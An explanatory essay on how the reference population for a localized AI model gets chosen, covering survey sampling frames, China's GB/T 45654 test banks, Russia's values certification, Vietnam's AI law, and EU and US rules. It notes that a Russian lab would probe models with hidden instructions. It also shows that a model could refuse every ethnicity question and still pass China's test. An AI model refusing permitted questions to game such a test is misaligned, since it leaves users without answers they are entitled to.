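# Who Chooses the Reference Population When an AI Model Is Localized for a Country

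## What a reference population is and where one gets chosen

*Localization vs. Internationalization*, a note from the web standards body W3C, defines localization as adapting a product to the "language, cultural and other requirements of a specific target market". These requirements include date formats, currency, symbols that might offend and differing laws. Because a chatbot built on a large language model gives advice, whoever localizes it also has to decide how it will talk about marriage, religion, duty to parents and the country's history.

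A reference population is the group whose language, opinions or norms a developer fits a model to, or judges it against, when adapting it for a country. OpenAI's localization policy, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), lists local languages and accents, local laws, and "cultural norms and values" together, but does not name the people whose norms and values would count.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of 70 works on how models handle human disagreement, treats the choice of reference population as a separate question from what the model should do. A model might lay out the range of views people hold, adopt one view on request, or give each answer as often as people give it. Each of these goals has a definite meaning only after someone specifies which people it refers to.

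Some governments prefer a national model, one that a developer builds or a state funds to serve a single country. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told a government summit in 2024 that such a model "codifies your culture", a remark quoted in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025). That study's criteria for a "sovereign" model include a domestic developer and training data that reflect the country's languages, culture and values. It counts models adapted from Meta's Llama 3 as clear cases, so a national model can differ little from a localized foreign one. Both require someone to choose whose culture within the country the model should reflect, a choice that Huang's phrase "your culture" leaves unstated.

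### How a country's norms get into a chatbot

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages that shape a chatbot's behaviour. In the first, called pretraining, developers collect and clean an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and train a model on it. Norms enter the model through the mix of text, usually without anyone deciding on them.

The result is a model that already has leanings before anyone localizes it. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, asked three open models for advice in 9,261 everyday situations across 75 countries. When the researchers named no country, the advice fitted the documented norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points. The models had also been trained further after pretraining,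 so the test does not isolate pretraining as the cause, but it does show the leanings a localizer starts with.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of material. Developers may use written examples of good answers, which can carry a country's norms quite directly, for instance when someone builds them from a national survey. Developers also pay raters to compare or score answers, and the training rewards the kind of answer the raters prefer. The scores reflect the raters' norms even if nobody asked about norms.

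After training, a company or its customer can put standing instructions at the start of every conversation, such as an order to follow a certain country's school curriculum. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, ranks instructions by authority, from fixed company rules at the top to guidelines that context alone can override at the bottom. In OpenAI's own consumer products, localization may override only those guidelines, except where legal compliance requires more. OpenAI's staff decide which level each instruction belongs to. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee may propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and a group drawn from many departments approves it.

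The last place where a reference population gets chosen is the output filter, a separate program that blocks or removes text. A filter can keep a subject out of the conversation, but it cannot make a model reason like a resident of the country. According to the safety report, different developers sometimes handle different stages, so one chatbot may combine an American company's pretraining, raters in a third country and a filter that a local operator wrote.

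### Target population, frame and sample

The terms survey researchers use to specify whom they mean carry over well. Statistics Canada's guideline *Coverage and frames* defines the target population as the set about which someone wants information. The sampling frame is the list, map or other device that gives access to its members. The sample is the set of people researchers select from the frame. A person who is in the target population but not in the frame cannot be selected, even if researchers draw a bigger sample.

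For example, researchers often compare language models with respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of values. According to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in New Zeland*, the target population was New Zealanders aged 18 or over. The team used the electoral roll as its sampling frame and posted questionnaires to people on it in 2019. The roll holds citizens and permanent residents, so it excludes workers on temporary visas. The team also expected older people on the roll to be overrepresented in the replies relative to younger people.

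The definition of a target population can change while its label stays the same. The World Values Survey archive defines the survey's target population as adults who have lived in a private household in the country for six months, regardless of nationality, citizenship or language. WVS Indonesia's account of the rules, *The World Values Survey*, defines it as citizens, with residents used instead only where migrants make up more than half the population.

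Singapore's 2002 World Values Survey sampled citizens only, according to IHSN (2014), a catalogue of household surveys. The 2019–20 round recruited citizens and permanent residents aged 21 and over, and the Institute of Policy Studies' *World Values Survey (Singapore Component)* describes the findings as representative of the "resident population". In Singapore's official usage, "resident" means a citizen or permanent resident, so the description is correct. But the Singapore government's *Overall Population* (2026) counts 1.98 million non-residents, most of them foreign workers, among the 6.21 million people living there in June 2026. A developer who downloads the file marked "Singapore" therefore gets the values of a population that excludes non-residents, who now make up almost a third of the people living there.

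### Five populations in one country

An invented country has ten million adults in four groups. A developer wants a chatbot to answer as people there would when a user asks whether a grown child needs their parents' consent before taking a job in another city.

| Group | Adults | Would answer yes | Use the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| City citizens who speak the official language | 4 million | 30% | 90% |
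| Rural citizens who speak the official language | 2 million | 60% | 50% |
| Citizens who speak only a minority language | 2 million | 80% | 30% |
| Foreign workers who do not speak the official language | 2 million | 70% | 60% |

The chatbot also has 200,000 paying users. Nine in ten are from the city group, and the rest are from the rural group that speaks the official language.

A population's overall answer is the average of its groups' answers, weighted by each group's share of that population. Wu and Bodhwani give the general formula. For residents, the overall answer is 0.4 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 = 54 percent. If people online answer like the rest of their group, the five candidates for "the country" have the following overall answers.

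| Reference population | Adults | Would answer yes |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 10 million | 54% |
| Citizens | 8 million | 50% |
| Internet users | 6.4 million | 47% |
| Speakers of the official language | 6 million | 40% |
| Paying users | 0.2 million | 33% |

People's opinions are the same in every row, and only the population counted changes. A model that gives the most common answer would advise asking the parents if the reference population is residents, but would advise that there is no need if it is internet users. Citizens are evenly split. None of the five choices is a mistake in itself. A tool that explains how to vote can reasonably use citizens, while a public health line should not leave out the foreign workers. The problem arises when a product carries the country's name and nobody has recorded which population it is based on.

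### Where the choice gets made

Hardly anyone picks a row from such a table. The reference population emerges from at least seven decisions, and different people usually make them.

- The legal text. Legislators and regulators decide whether a model must follow declared national values or represent particular groups, and whether the duty speaks of citizens, residents or simply "the people".
- The contract. Ministry officials and company staff agree on what the government will pay for and who will use it. OpenAI attributes the demand for localized models to governments, and its pilot in Estonia serves students and builds in local curricula. In India, as *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes, the state puts about 1.14 billion dollars into a programme that includes computing power and multilingual tools from private firms.
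- The languages. Product teams or funders choose these, and a language is a poor stand-in for a country. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, wanted to fine-tune models towards Mexico and found that the existing "Spanish" training set pooled Mexicans with Argentines, so they rebuilt it. Even "speakers" needs a definition: *Location Not Found* (2026), a study of local bias in multilingual models, counts second-language speakers along with native ones.
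- The data source. A developer's data team normally takes what it can get. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025), which creates invented people to match a real population, uses more than a million answers to a personality test from 223 countries and regions. All of them come from volunteers who took the test online in English.
- The raters. The developer or a contractor recruits them and decides who counts as a member of the culture. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, screened over 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore by nationality, ethnicity, residence, main language, family background and the identity they gave themselves. The researchers aimed to cover the variation within each community and do not claim an exact match to its population. Critics in *'Too much alignment; not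 enough culture'* (2025) object to this whole approach of sorting culture by nationality, ethnicity or language, which in their view turns it into static stereotypes.
- The weights. Statisticians or data scientists decide how much each group's answers count. The Singapore team adjusted its sample to the age, gender and race of adult residents, as the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2021) reports. Weights change which answer comes out on top, but they cannot bring back a group with no respondents.
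- The test set. Whoever writes the test, often academics with no part in the product, decides what counts as a good result. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (2026) checked collections of invented people for seven countries against official statistics, then repeated the check for five of them with the census that each collection cites. For four countries the number of warning flags moved by at most one. For India, whose census dates from 2011, it went from four to seven.

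Earlier choices limit later ones. A law may refer to the whole population, but if the contract covers two languages and the data team collects answers online, people who speak a third language and have no internet access are excluded before any rater sees a question.

### Facts, law and values

People who say a model "understands" a country tend to conflate three things: knowing facts about the country, obeying its law, and sharing its people's values. Only sharing values needs a reference population in the full sense. The date of independence does not depend on whom one asks, and a statute binds even people who dislike it. But a country's answer to whether a grown child should ask permission before moving away can only come from the views of its people.

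Yao and colleagues used a model to sort candidate questions and kept only those where the central judgment depends on values or social norms rather than on objective facts or rules.

Facts and law still favour some groups. A curriculum committee picks which events pupils learn, and a legislature may write one religion's idea of marriage into the code. Statements about customs are the hardest to classify. "Gifts are not opened immediately", one of the Indonesian norms that Arif and colleagues tested, is worded as a fact but can only be true of some share of some population. The researchers acknowledge that people within a country differ. They took their norms from the Cultural Atlas, an online set of country profiles, so whoever wrote those profiles chose the reference population for the test.

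The results also show that the three models identified norms more reliably than they applied them. Given the name of the country and two options, the models picked the documented behaviour in 76 to 87 percent of cases. When they gave advice freely, only 58 to 75 percent of their answers fitted it. A developer who reports the multiple-choice score is mostly reporting whether the model can identify the norm.

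### Declared doctrine and measured opinion

"The values of the nation" can mean a doctrine or a distribution of opinion. A doctrine is a text in which a state sets out the nation's values, and rules in China and Russia are based on such texts. Researchers measure a distribution of opinion by surveying people, and they report the percentage who gave each answer, with a margin of error and a date.

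To test a model against a doctrine, an inspector compares its output with the text, so citizens who disagree with the doctrine don't affect the result. A researcher testing the model against measured opinion compares how often it gives each answer with how often people do, and dissenters are counted among those people. A doctrine doesn't need a sampling frame because officials draft it in the name of the whole people, and their judgment takes the place of a survey sample.

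A model can follow a country's official doctrine without matching the values of its people. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with the measured cultural values of six countries. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were the furthest from China's values, at more than 40 points per dimension on average, and DeepSeek V3.1 was close to those of the United States. The study did not examine whether these models follow official Chinese doctrine. They might, since a model can avoid every forbidden statement and still answer everyday questions as few people in China would.

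Some doctrines go further and present their values as ones the people already hold. Researchers can check that claim with a survey if the sampling frame includes people who are likely to disagree and those people can answer without fear.

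## Laws that require models to follow national values: China, Russia and Vietnam

A national-values rule legally requires a model's output to agree with values the state has declared to be the nation's. China has had one since 2023, and Vietnam and Russia added theirs in 2026. China's rule covers chatbots and other generative services for the public. Russia's covers only models whose developers apply for a special status, and Vietnam's is a general principle for all work on AI.

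The three governments also differ in how far they have made their required values testable. China has a national standard that sets question counts and pass marks. Russia's digital ministry published draft testing rules at the end of November 2026. Vietnam's law states the principle but doesn't set a test for it.

### China's values as a list of prohibited content

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which require providers to uphold the "core socialist values". These are twelve values that the Communist Party set out in 2012, including prosperity, harmony, equality, patriotism and friendliness. The measures do not explain how a chatbot should uphold values such as harmony or friendliness. Article 4 then lists what a service must not generate, including calls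 to overthrow the socialist system, threats to national security, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, ethnic discrimination, obscenity and false information. It also requires providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, region, sex and several other traits when they choose training data, design algorithms and run the service.

Providers must register services that can shape public opinion. Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, calls registration the most important tool for enforcing the measures. A provider submits documents showing how it complies, and officials test the model themselves before it reaches the public. An order to uphold the core socialist values gives a provider little idea of what to put in those documents.

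A national standard, GB/T 45654, fills that gap. Regulators issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the final text into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The "T" means the standard is recommended rather than binding, but its introduction ties it to registration, so a provider who ignores it takes a risk.

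An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. The standard sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk. For two of the groups, it also sets a minimum number of keywords that providers use to screen text.

| Group of risks | Number | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, ethnic hatred | 200 | 50 |
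| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, regional origin, gender, age | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | None | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy | None | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | None | 20 |

In this list, the core socialist values amount to eight kinds of prohibited content. Answers do not have to express any of the twelve values, so a chatbot can pass without showing patriotism or friendliness. Advice about marriage, work or ageing parents is not tested unless it involves one of the listed risks, and developers can choose whose norms shape that advice. This is consistent with the gap between DeepSeek's models and China's measured values in the six-country comparison. DeepSeek helped draft the standard,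 which would not require the company to close that gap.

The standard refers indirectly to a population in one place, where it requires providers to take technical steps to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". It does not define whose perception counts as mainstream, and an assessor only has to check that the provider has taken such steps.

Two of the groups cover ethnicity, one through ethnic hatred and the other through ethnic discrimination. Both entries protect minorities from hostile output. But the group with ethnic hatred also includes separatism and damage to national unity, and a cautious developer could read a question about a minority's grievances as either. Providers write their own procedures for deciding when an answer falls under a risk, so a company's content-safety staff initially decide how to classify such cases.

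### Which texts and which annotators

The standard also covers training data. Before collecting text from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the provider samples it. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", which covers every risk in the first four groups, the provider may not collect from that source. After collection, the provider samples again and applies the same limit, then filters everything that remains. An assessor checks at least 4,000 items by hand, and 96 percent of them must be clean. The assessor also checks at least a tenth of the data with software, and 98 percent of that must be clean.

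The 5 percent limit applies to a whole source, so it can remove far more than the offending text. Suppose members of a minority use a web forum for recipes, jokes and family advice, and a provider judges 6 percent of the posts harmful to national unity. The provider then has to leave out the whole forum, including the other 94 percent of posts, which show how those people talk about everyday life.

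Providers who use foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, though the standard gives no ratio. CSET's translators note that the Chinese word for "foreign" here means outside mainland China's borders. Text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, a large part of the world's Chinese-language writing, therefore counts as foreign.

The standard requires annotators, the people who label data or check answers, to pass an assessment on the relevant laws, the labelling rules and how to spot risks. No one may review their own labels, and a reviewer must approve every label meant to make the model safer. The standard sets no requirements for annotators' backgrounds, so a provider does not have to recruit them from more than one region, ethnic group or generation.

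### What a model must refuse and what it must answer

Providers have to build three banks of test questions and update them at least once a month.

| Question bank | Minimum size | What it must cover | Questions drawn for the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 | All 31 risks | At least 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
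| Questions to refuse | 500 | The 17 values and discrimination risks, 20 questions each | At least 300 | Model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions not to refuse | 500 | 13 topics, 20 questions each | At least 300 | Model refuses at most 5% |

A model should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal content, and answer everything else. Without the third bank, a developer could pass by making the model refuse anything close to politics. That bank covers China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history and heroic martyrs, along with gender, age, occupation and health.

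A general chatbot must therefore answer questions about ethnicity, among other subjects, but the pass mark makes this a weak guarantee. A bank of 500 questions needs only 20 on ethnicity, so a random draw of 300 would contain about 12. The model may refuse up to 15 of the 300, so it could refuse all 12 questions about ethnicity and still pass.

The same arithmetic applies to discrimination. If 50 of 2,000 questions deal with ethnic discrimination, a draw of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. The model may fail 100 questions, so it could give discriminatory answers to all 25 and still pass if it failed no more than 75 others. The standard has no separate pass mark for these questions, so a developer that wanted to treat minorities well would have to set one.

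An exception for specialized models weakens the guarantee. A model for a particular field may leave out topics unrelated to that field, but the provider must then move those topics to the bank of questions to refuse. A tax or engineering assistant could therefore follow the rule and still refuse every question about ethnic groups. The banks must also cover each language the service supports, but a provider whose service does not support Tibetan or Uyghur has no duty to write questions in that language.

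### Who writes the questions in China

The provider writes all three banks and runs the tests, or hires an outside agency to do so. Bit Wise, writing about the May 2024 draft, cites industry insiders who say almost nobody hired one. The provider then submits its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its annotation rules to the authorities.

Officials also run their own tests, which need not resemble those in the standard. Provincial offices of the Cyberspace Administration often demand higher scores than the published ones, according to NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services. Bit Wise cites the company's advice that developers prepare at least 5,000 to 10,000 questions, rather than the published 2,000, and show a refusal rate of 97 percent, rather than the published 95.

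The standard names 41 drafting organizations, including Baidu, the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei, leading universities, and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. None of them represents an ethnic minority or a religious community. Each provider must offer a channel for complaints and set a time limit for dealing with them. Members of the public can use it to object to an answer, but this gives them no part in choosing the test questions.

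### Russia's sovereign and national models

The State Duma passed Russia's AI law on 8 July 2026, and the upper house approved it on 17 July. Кузнецов (2026), in *Путин подписал закон, закладывающий правовую основу для развития ИИ в России*, reported on 26 July that President Vladimir Putin had signed it. The law takes effect on 1 September 2026, according to ПрофиСинема's *Владимир Путин подписал закон о поддержке развития ИИ*.

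The law has only 13 articles and leaves most of the detail to the government. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Lidings, explains that the law covers large general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Developers can apply for "sovereign" status for a model that is entirely the work of a Russian developer, or "national" status for one that may include foreign components under an open licence. A Russian company could therefore adapt an open Chinese or American model and still qualify as the developer of a national model. For either status, the developer must be a Russian company, the data must stay in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and the model must comply with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

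The status can bring money, guarantees and other state support. *Российским ИИ-моделям придется пройти тест на традиционные ценности ради господдержки* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the news site SecurityLab, also lists preferences in public procurement, access to data in government systems and priority for use in some sectors. The industry body Digital Economy named education and public services as the first of these sectors. A model that passed the values test could therefore reach pupils and people applying for benefits before its competitors.

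Developers who don't want the status can skip the test, and foreign models remain legal. But from 1 March 2027 the government may specify cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. According to Thotahewage and Tarasenko, the bill's explanatory note mainly mentions state information systems, but they warn that the final list could be longer. The test may therefore eventually become mandatory for anyone who sells AI to the state. Systems already running models on 1 March 2027 have until September 2032 to switch, if they keep their data in Russia.

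### From several laboratories to one institute

In late July and early August 2026, officials and technology companies discussed how the test would work. Under the plan that Antipov describes, a developer would first test its own model using a common method, then submit an application with details of the model's architecture and filters. An accredited laboratory would review the results, question the model and try to break its restrictions with hidden instructions. The state and business would prepare the test sets together. A government commission would receive the laboratory's opinion, and the digital ministry would make the final decision.

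CNews' *Российские ИИ будут проверять на духовность и нравственность* (2026) reported that officials and companies had agreed to have several independent laboratories check Russian AI models for spirituality and morality, instead of a single appointed organization.

The draft rules that the ministry published at the end of November name only one organization, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Sostav.ru's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026) and *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) from the television channel Дождь (TV Rain) describe a procedure with four main steps.

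1. The developer discloses the model's architecture and number of parameters, confirms that its servers are in Russia and gives the institute unlimited access to the model's programming interface.
2. The institute puts test tasks to the model and assesses the answers against reference data, partly with other models that act as graders. The federal budget pays for this.
3. The developer takes the institute's report to the digital ministry, which checks the papers and sends them to the security agencies for approval.
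4. A government commission on digital development makes the final decision, and the ministry enters the model in a register that it plans to make public.

Under the draft, the institute's test tasks would be updated and made public no more than once a year. Outsiders could still read the questions, which China's standard does not provide for. The duty to conform to traditional values is already law, but the rules for officially demonstrating conformity are still a draft open to public discussion, with a planned start on 1 March 2027.

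### Whose traditions count as Russia's

Antipov reports that the officials consider presidential decree 809 sufficient and do not plan to write a new list of values for AI. Putin signed the decree in November 2022, and its values include patriotism, a strong family, mercy, justice, collectivism and historical memory.

Russia's decree comes closer than China's appendix to naming a population. It describes the values as moral guidelines passed from generation to generation and formed in the history of the country's "multinational people". It says Christianity, Islam, Buddhism, Judaism and other religions greatly influenced these values, and it gives Orthodox Christianity a special role. It is therefore a doctrine that presents its values as ones the people already hold.

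But nobody who tests a model has to ask those people. The most important decision is what counts as a correct answer about mercy or patriotism, and the reference data will contain that decision. Suppose a user asks whether a daughter may marry outside her family's faith. An Orthodox priest, an imam in Dagestan and a secular engineer in Moscow could all appeal to "a strong family" and write three different reference answers. The grading models would then apply whichever answer the institute gave them.

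Under the August plan, the digital ministry, the domestic security service (FSB) and the technical security regulator (FSTEC) would help set the criteria. Российская газета's *На площадке АНО "Цифровая экономика" обсудили подзаконные акты по ИИ* (2026) reports that representatives of the regulator and leading technology companies took part in the talks on the by-laws. As Sostav.ru and Дождь describe it, the November procedure gives roles to the institute, the ministry, the security agencies and the commission, but none to religious or ethnic communities. These communities could comment during the public discussion, like anyone else.

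### Vietnam's two aims

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence has been in force since 1 March 2026. Article 4, on basic principles, requires compliance with ethical standards and Vietnamese cultural values, alongside fairness and non-discrimination. Unlike the Chinese and Russian texts that deal with ethnicity or "peoples" in general, the law names ethnic minorities, both in Article 5, on state policy, and in Article 7, which prohibits using AI to exploit the weaknesses of vulnerable groups. It also mentions data in minority languages.

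How compatible these aims are depends on what "Vietnamese" means in Article 4. The state recognizes 54 ethnic groups, and the Kinh make up about 85 percent of the population. If the cultural values are those that all 54 groups share, a model can respect them and serve minorities equally well. If developers take the values from Kinh customs, the two aims conflict wherever minority customs differ.

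Customs for the care of ageing parents, for example, differ among Vietnam's ethnic groups. Kinh tradition gives much of the duty to sons, particularly the eldest. Among the Ede of the Central Highlands, who trace descent through the mother, the youngest daughter usually inherits the family house and looks after the parents. A chatbot that tells an Ede family to rely on the eldest son follows Vietnamese cultural values as the Kinh majority understands them, but gives that family poor advice.

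Even with more data in minority languages, a developer could build a model that speaks fluent Ede but gives advice based on Kinh values. Articles 5 and 7 treat minorities as people to include and protect, which is valuable, but neither gives them authority over what counts as a cultural value.

The law provides for a national AI ethics framework, which could define the term more precisely. The law sets general principles for the framework, such as avoiding harm, fairness and respect for human rights, and encourages developers to apply it without requiring them to. A developer who wants to take minority customs into account can find some support in the principle of fairness, but the framework does not require other developers to do the same.

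### Doctrine, population or authority

All three countries name a doctrine, though in very different detail. They differ more in who has the power to interpret it.

| | China | Russia | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Core socialist values, applied as eight kinds of prohibited content | Traditional values, listed in decree 809 | Vietnamese cultural values, which the law does not list |
| Population | None, apart from an undefined "mainstream perception" | The "multinational people" in the decree, but nobody in the testing procedure | Ethnic minorities, as groups to support and protect |
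| Who interprets the doctrine | Developers write the questions, and officials run further tests | One state institute tests, and a government commission decides | Developers, for want of a values test in the law |

The three countries' rules would treat the question about a grown child who wants to take a job in another city differently. In China, a model would pass whether it answered that the child needs the parents' consent or that the child doesn't, because neither answer involves a listed risk. In Russia, the result would depend on whether the institute included such a question and on how its reference answer interpreted "a strong family". In Vietnam, the principle clearly applies, because duty to parents is a cultural value, but a developer has no official answer to compare the model's answer with.

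None of the three countries' rules requires anyone to find out what residents think. A developer could rely on a survey of the whole population or on the opinions of its own staff in the capital without breaking any of them. So a national-values rule can strictly forbid certain statements and still let the company choose the reference population for ordinary advice.

### The governments' reasons and the objections

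According to Дождь, Putin justified the Russian rule by saying that a model trained on "alien values" suggests them to people without their noticing, and that Russia must therefore control the behaviour of its own models. Говорит Москва's *Президент России подписал базовый закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026) lists technological independence and the safety of the individual and society among the law's aims. The introduction to China's standard states that generative AI has brought many new cybersecurity risks and that the country urgently needs minimum safety requirements.

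Arif and colleagues found a lean towards English-speaking countries' norms, which is some evidence for the first half of Putin's argument, but they did not measure whether users adopt those norms. A values test would reduce the bias only if it included everyday advice, which China's does not and Russia's may not.

Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026), from an American think tank, argues that the Russian law puts domestic models under state control and that Moscow now wants to export the same arrangement. RT на русском's *В России подготовили новую версию законопроекта об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), from a state-run outlet, instead described the June rewrite of the bill as a move from strict regulation to stimulating the industry. The government can answer its critics by noting that developers choose whether to apply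 for approval. That answer is fair for a company that sells only to private customers but much weaker for one that needs public contracts, because from March 2027 the government can reserve some uses for approved models, and the security agencies have a role in approving them.

Another objection is that nobody can measure such values. Antipov says the main unsolved problem is translating civic-mindedness, justice and historical memory into technical criteria. Experts cited in the same article propose a single fixed set of test queries, reproducible results and retesting after each model update. Researchers at the Ivannikov Institute made a related point before the ministry chose it as the tester. *Разработка безопасного ПО, реализующего технологии ИИ* (Падарян, Соснина and Турдаков, 2026), presented at a forum in May, says that people were already ignoring AI initiatives without clear criteria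 and tools for checking them.

The November draft partly answers this objection, because fixed tasks and reference data should let two testers reach the same result. But they cannot show that the reference answer is the right reading of "justice", or that most Russians would agree with it. China avoided this difficulty by testing for prohibited content, which is easier to recognize, but that leaves the positive values untested.

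Chinese companies have complained mainly about cost and access to data. In an April 2024 article that Bit Wise quotes, Alibaba asked regulators to let developers choose training data more freely, as long as they respected national security, personal information and trade secrets, and to control the remaining risks at the output stage. Freer choice would also help groups whose writing the 5 percent limit can exclude. Regulators would probably reply that a model can't repeat what it never learned, an approach that Chinese industry analysts call "safe in, safe out". The final standard still restricts both data and output, although Alibaba's cloud business helped to draft it.

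It is less certain that providers obey the data rules. In its introduction to the translation, CSET questions how far regulators can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing, cited by Bit Wise, argues that a company can use non-compliant data and conceal it. If companies do this, the limits on sources mainly restrict developers who report honestly, and the filed documents are a poor guide to whose writing a model was trained on.

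## Laws that ask for representative data or neutral answers: the European Union and the United States

EU law requires the providers of some AI systems to use data that represent the people those systems affect. The US government requires companies that sell it language models to make them truthful and ideologically neutral. Unlike China, Russia and Vietnam, neither requires models to follow declared national values. Under the EU rule, a developer identifies the reference population from the product's purpose. The US rule doesn't mention a population, and its supporters can argue that it doesn't need one.

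### Article 10 and the people a system affects

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by risk and has separate rules for general-purpose models based on their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). Article 10 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess claims for public benefits or score people's credit.

Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, data used to train and test such a system must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Where applicable, the data must have suitable statistical properties for the persons or groups the system is meant to assess. They must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system.

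The target population therefore depends on how the system is used, not on nationality. A tool that assesses housing claims in Brussels needs data that represent the people who claim housing support there, whatever their nationality. A sample of Belgian citizens would be unsuitable, and so would a sample of the tool's users, who are case handlers rather than claimants.

The provider still has a good deal of influence over which people the data must represent. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider that specifies "applications written in French or Dutch" has narrowed the population before collecting any data. The Act also sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently" representative data.

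But the provider must also work out what its data are supposed to measure and represent, and identify any gaps in them that would prevent compliance. This comes closer to making a developer state its reference population than anything in the Chinese, Russian or Vietnamese rules.

Article 10 is about errors, safety and discrimination. It doesn't require a model's advice to match the opinions of the people in the data. A provider could include Roma claimants in the right proportion and still build a chatbot whose advice is based on the majority's ideas about family.

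### Which chatbots fall outside

A general chatbot that gives advice on work, marriage or ageing parents is not a high-risk system, and the separate rules for general-purpose models have no equivalent of Article 10. If a public agency uses such a chatbot to assess claims, the agency takes on a provider's duties under the Act.

Small differences in function decide whether Article 10 applies. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples for public benefits.

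| What the tool does | Classification |
|---|---|
| Recommends whether to grant someone unemployment benefit | High-risk |
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application | High-risk |
| Answers a case handler's factual questions, such as the applicant's age | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Translates applications written in a foreign language | Exempt, as a narrow procedural and preparatory task |
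| Suggests suitable services to people and pre-fills their applications | Out of scope |

These examples come from draft guidelines, and the European Commission describes them as neither exhaustive nor final. The exemption for translation is the most questionable. The Commission reasons that translation does not decide whether someone is eligible, but a mistranslated sentence about income can get a claim rejected, and only people who don't write in the official language run that risk.

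### Using data on ethnicity

To find out whether a system treats an ethnic minority worse, a developer usually has to know who belongs to that minority. EU data protection law forbids processing data on ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or health, with some exceptions. The AI Act added an exception for finding and correcting bias, originally in Article 10(5). In *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, van Bekkum (2024) analysed this exception as part of a conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law.

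In 2026, EU legislators moved the exception to a new article and widened it. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, the provider of a high-risk system may process sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary to correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The provider must record why it needed the sensitive data, protect it with measures such as pseudonyms, restrict access to it and give other parties no access. It must delete the data when it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

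Developers of other systems and models may now use the exception on the same conditions, provided the bias could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The maker of a general chatbot could therefore test its answers by ethnic group, but the article expressly creates no obligation to do so. The ban on sharing the data protects people whose ethnicity could expose them to harm, but also makes it hard for a minority association to repeat a developer's test on the same data.

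### When Article 10 applies

Article 10 does not bind anyone yet. It was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed it. That regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include benefits tools, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products.

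Under the transitional rules in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies to most systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. The 2024 version of the Act gave existing systems meant for public authorities until August 2030 to comply, whether or not their design changes.

### What the American order requires

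President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It covers only the language models that federal agencies buy, and Trump wrote in it that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. Under the order, agencies may buy only models built according to two principles.

- Truth-seeking. The model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
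- Ideological neutrality. The model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

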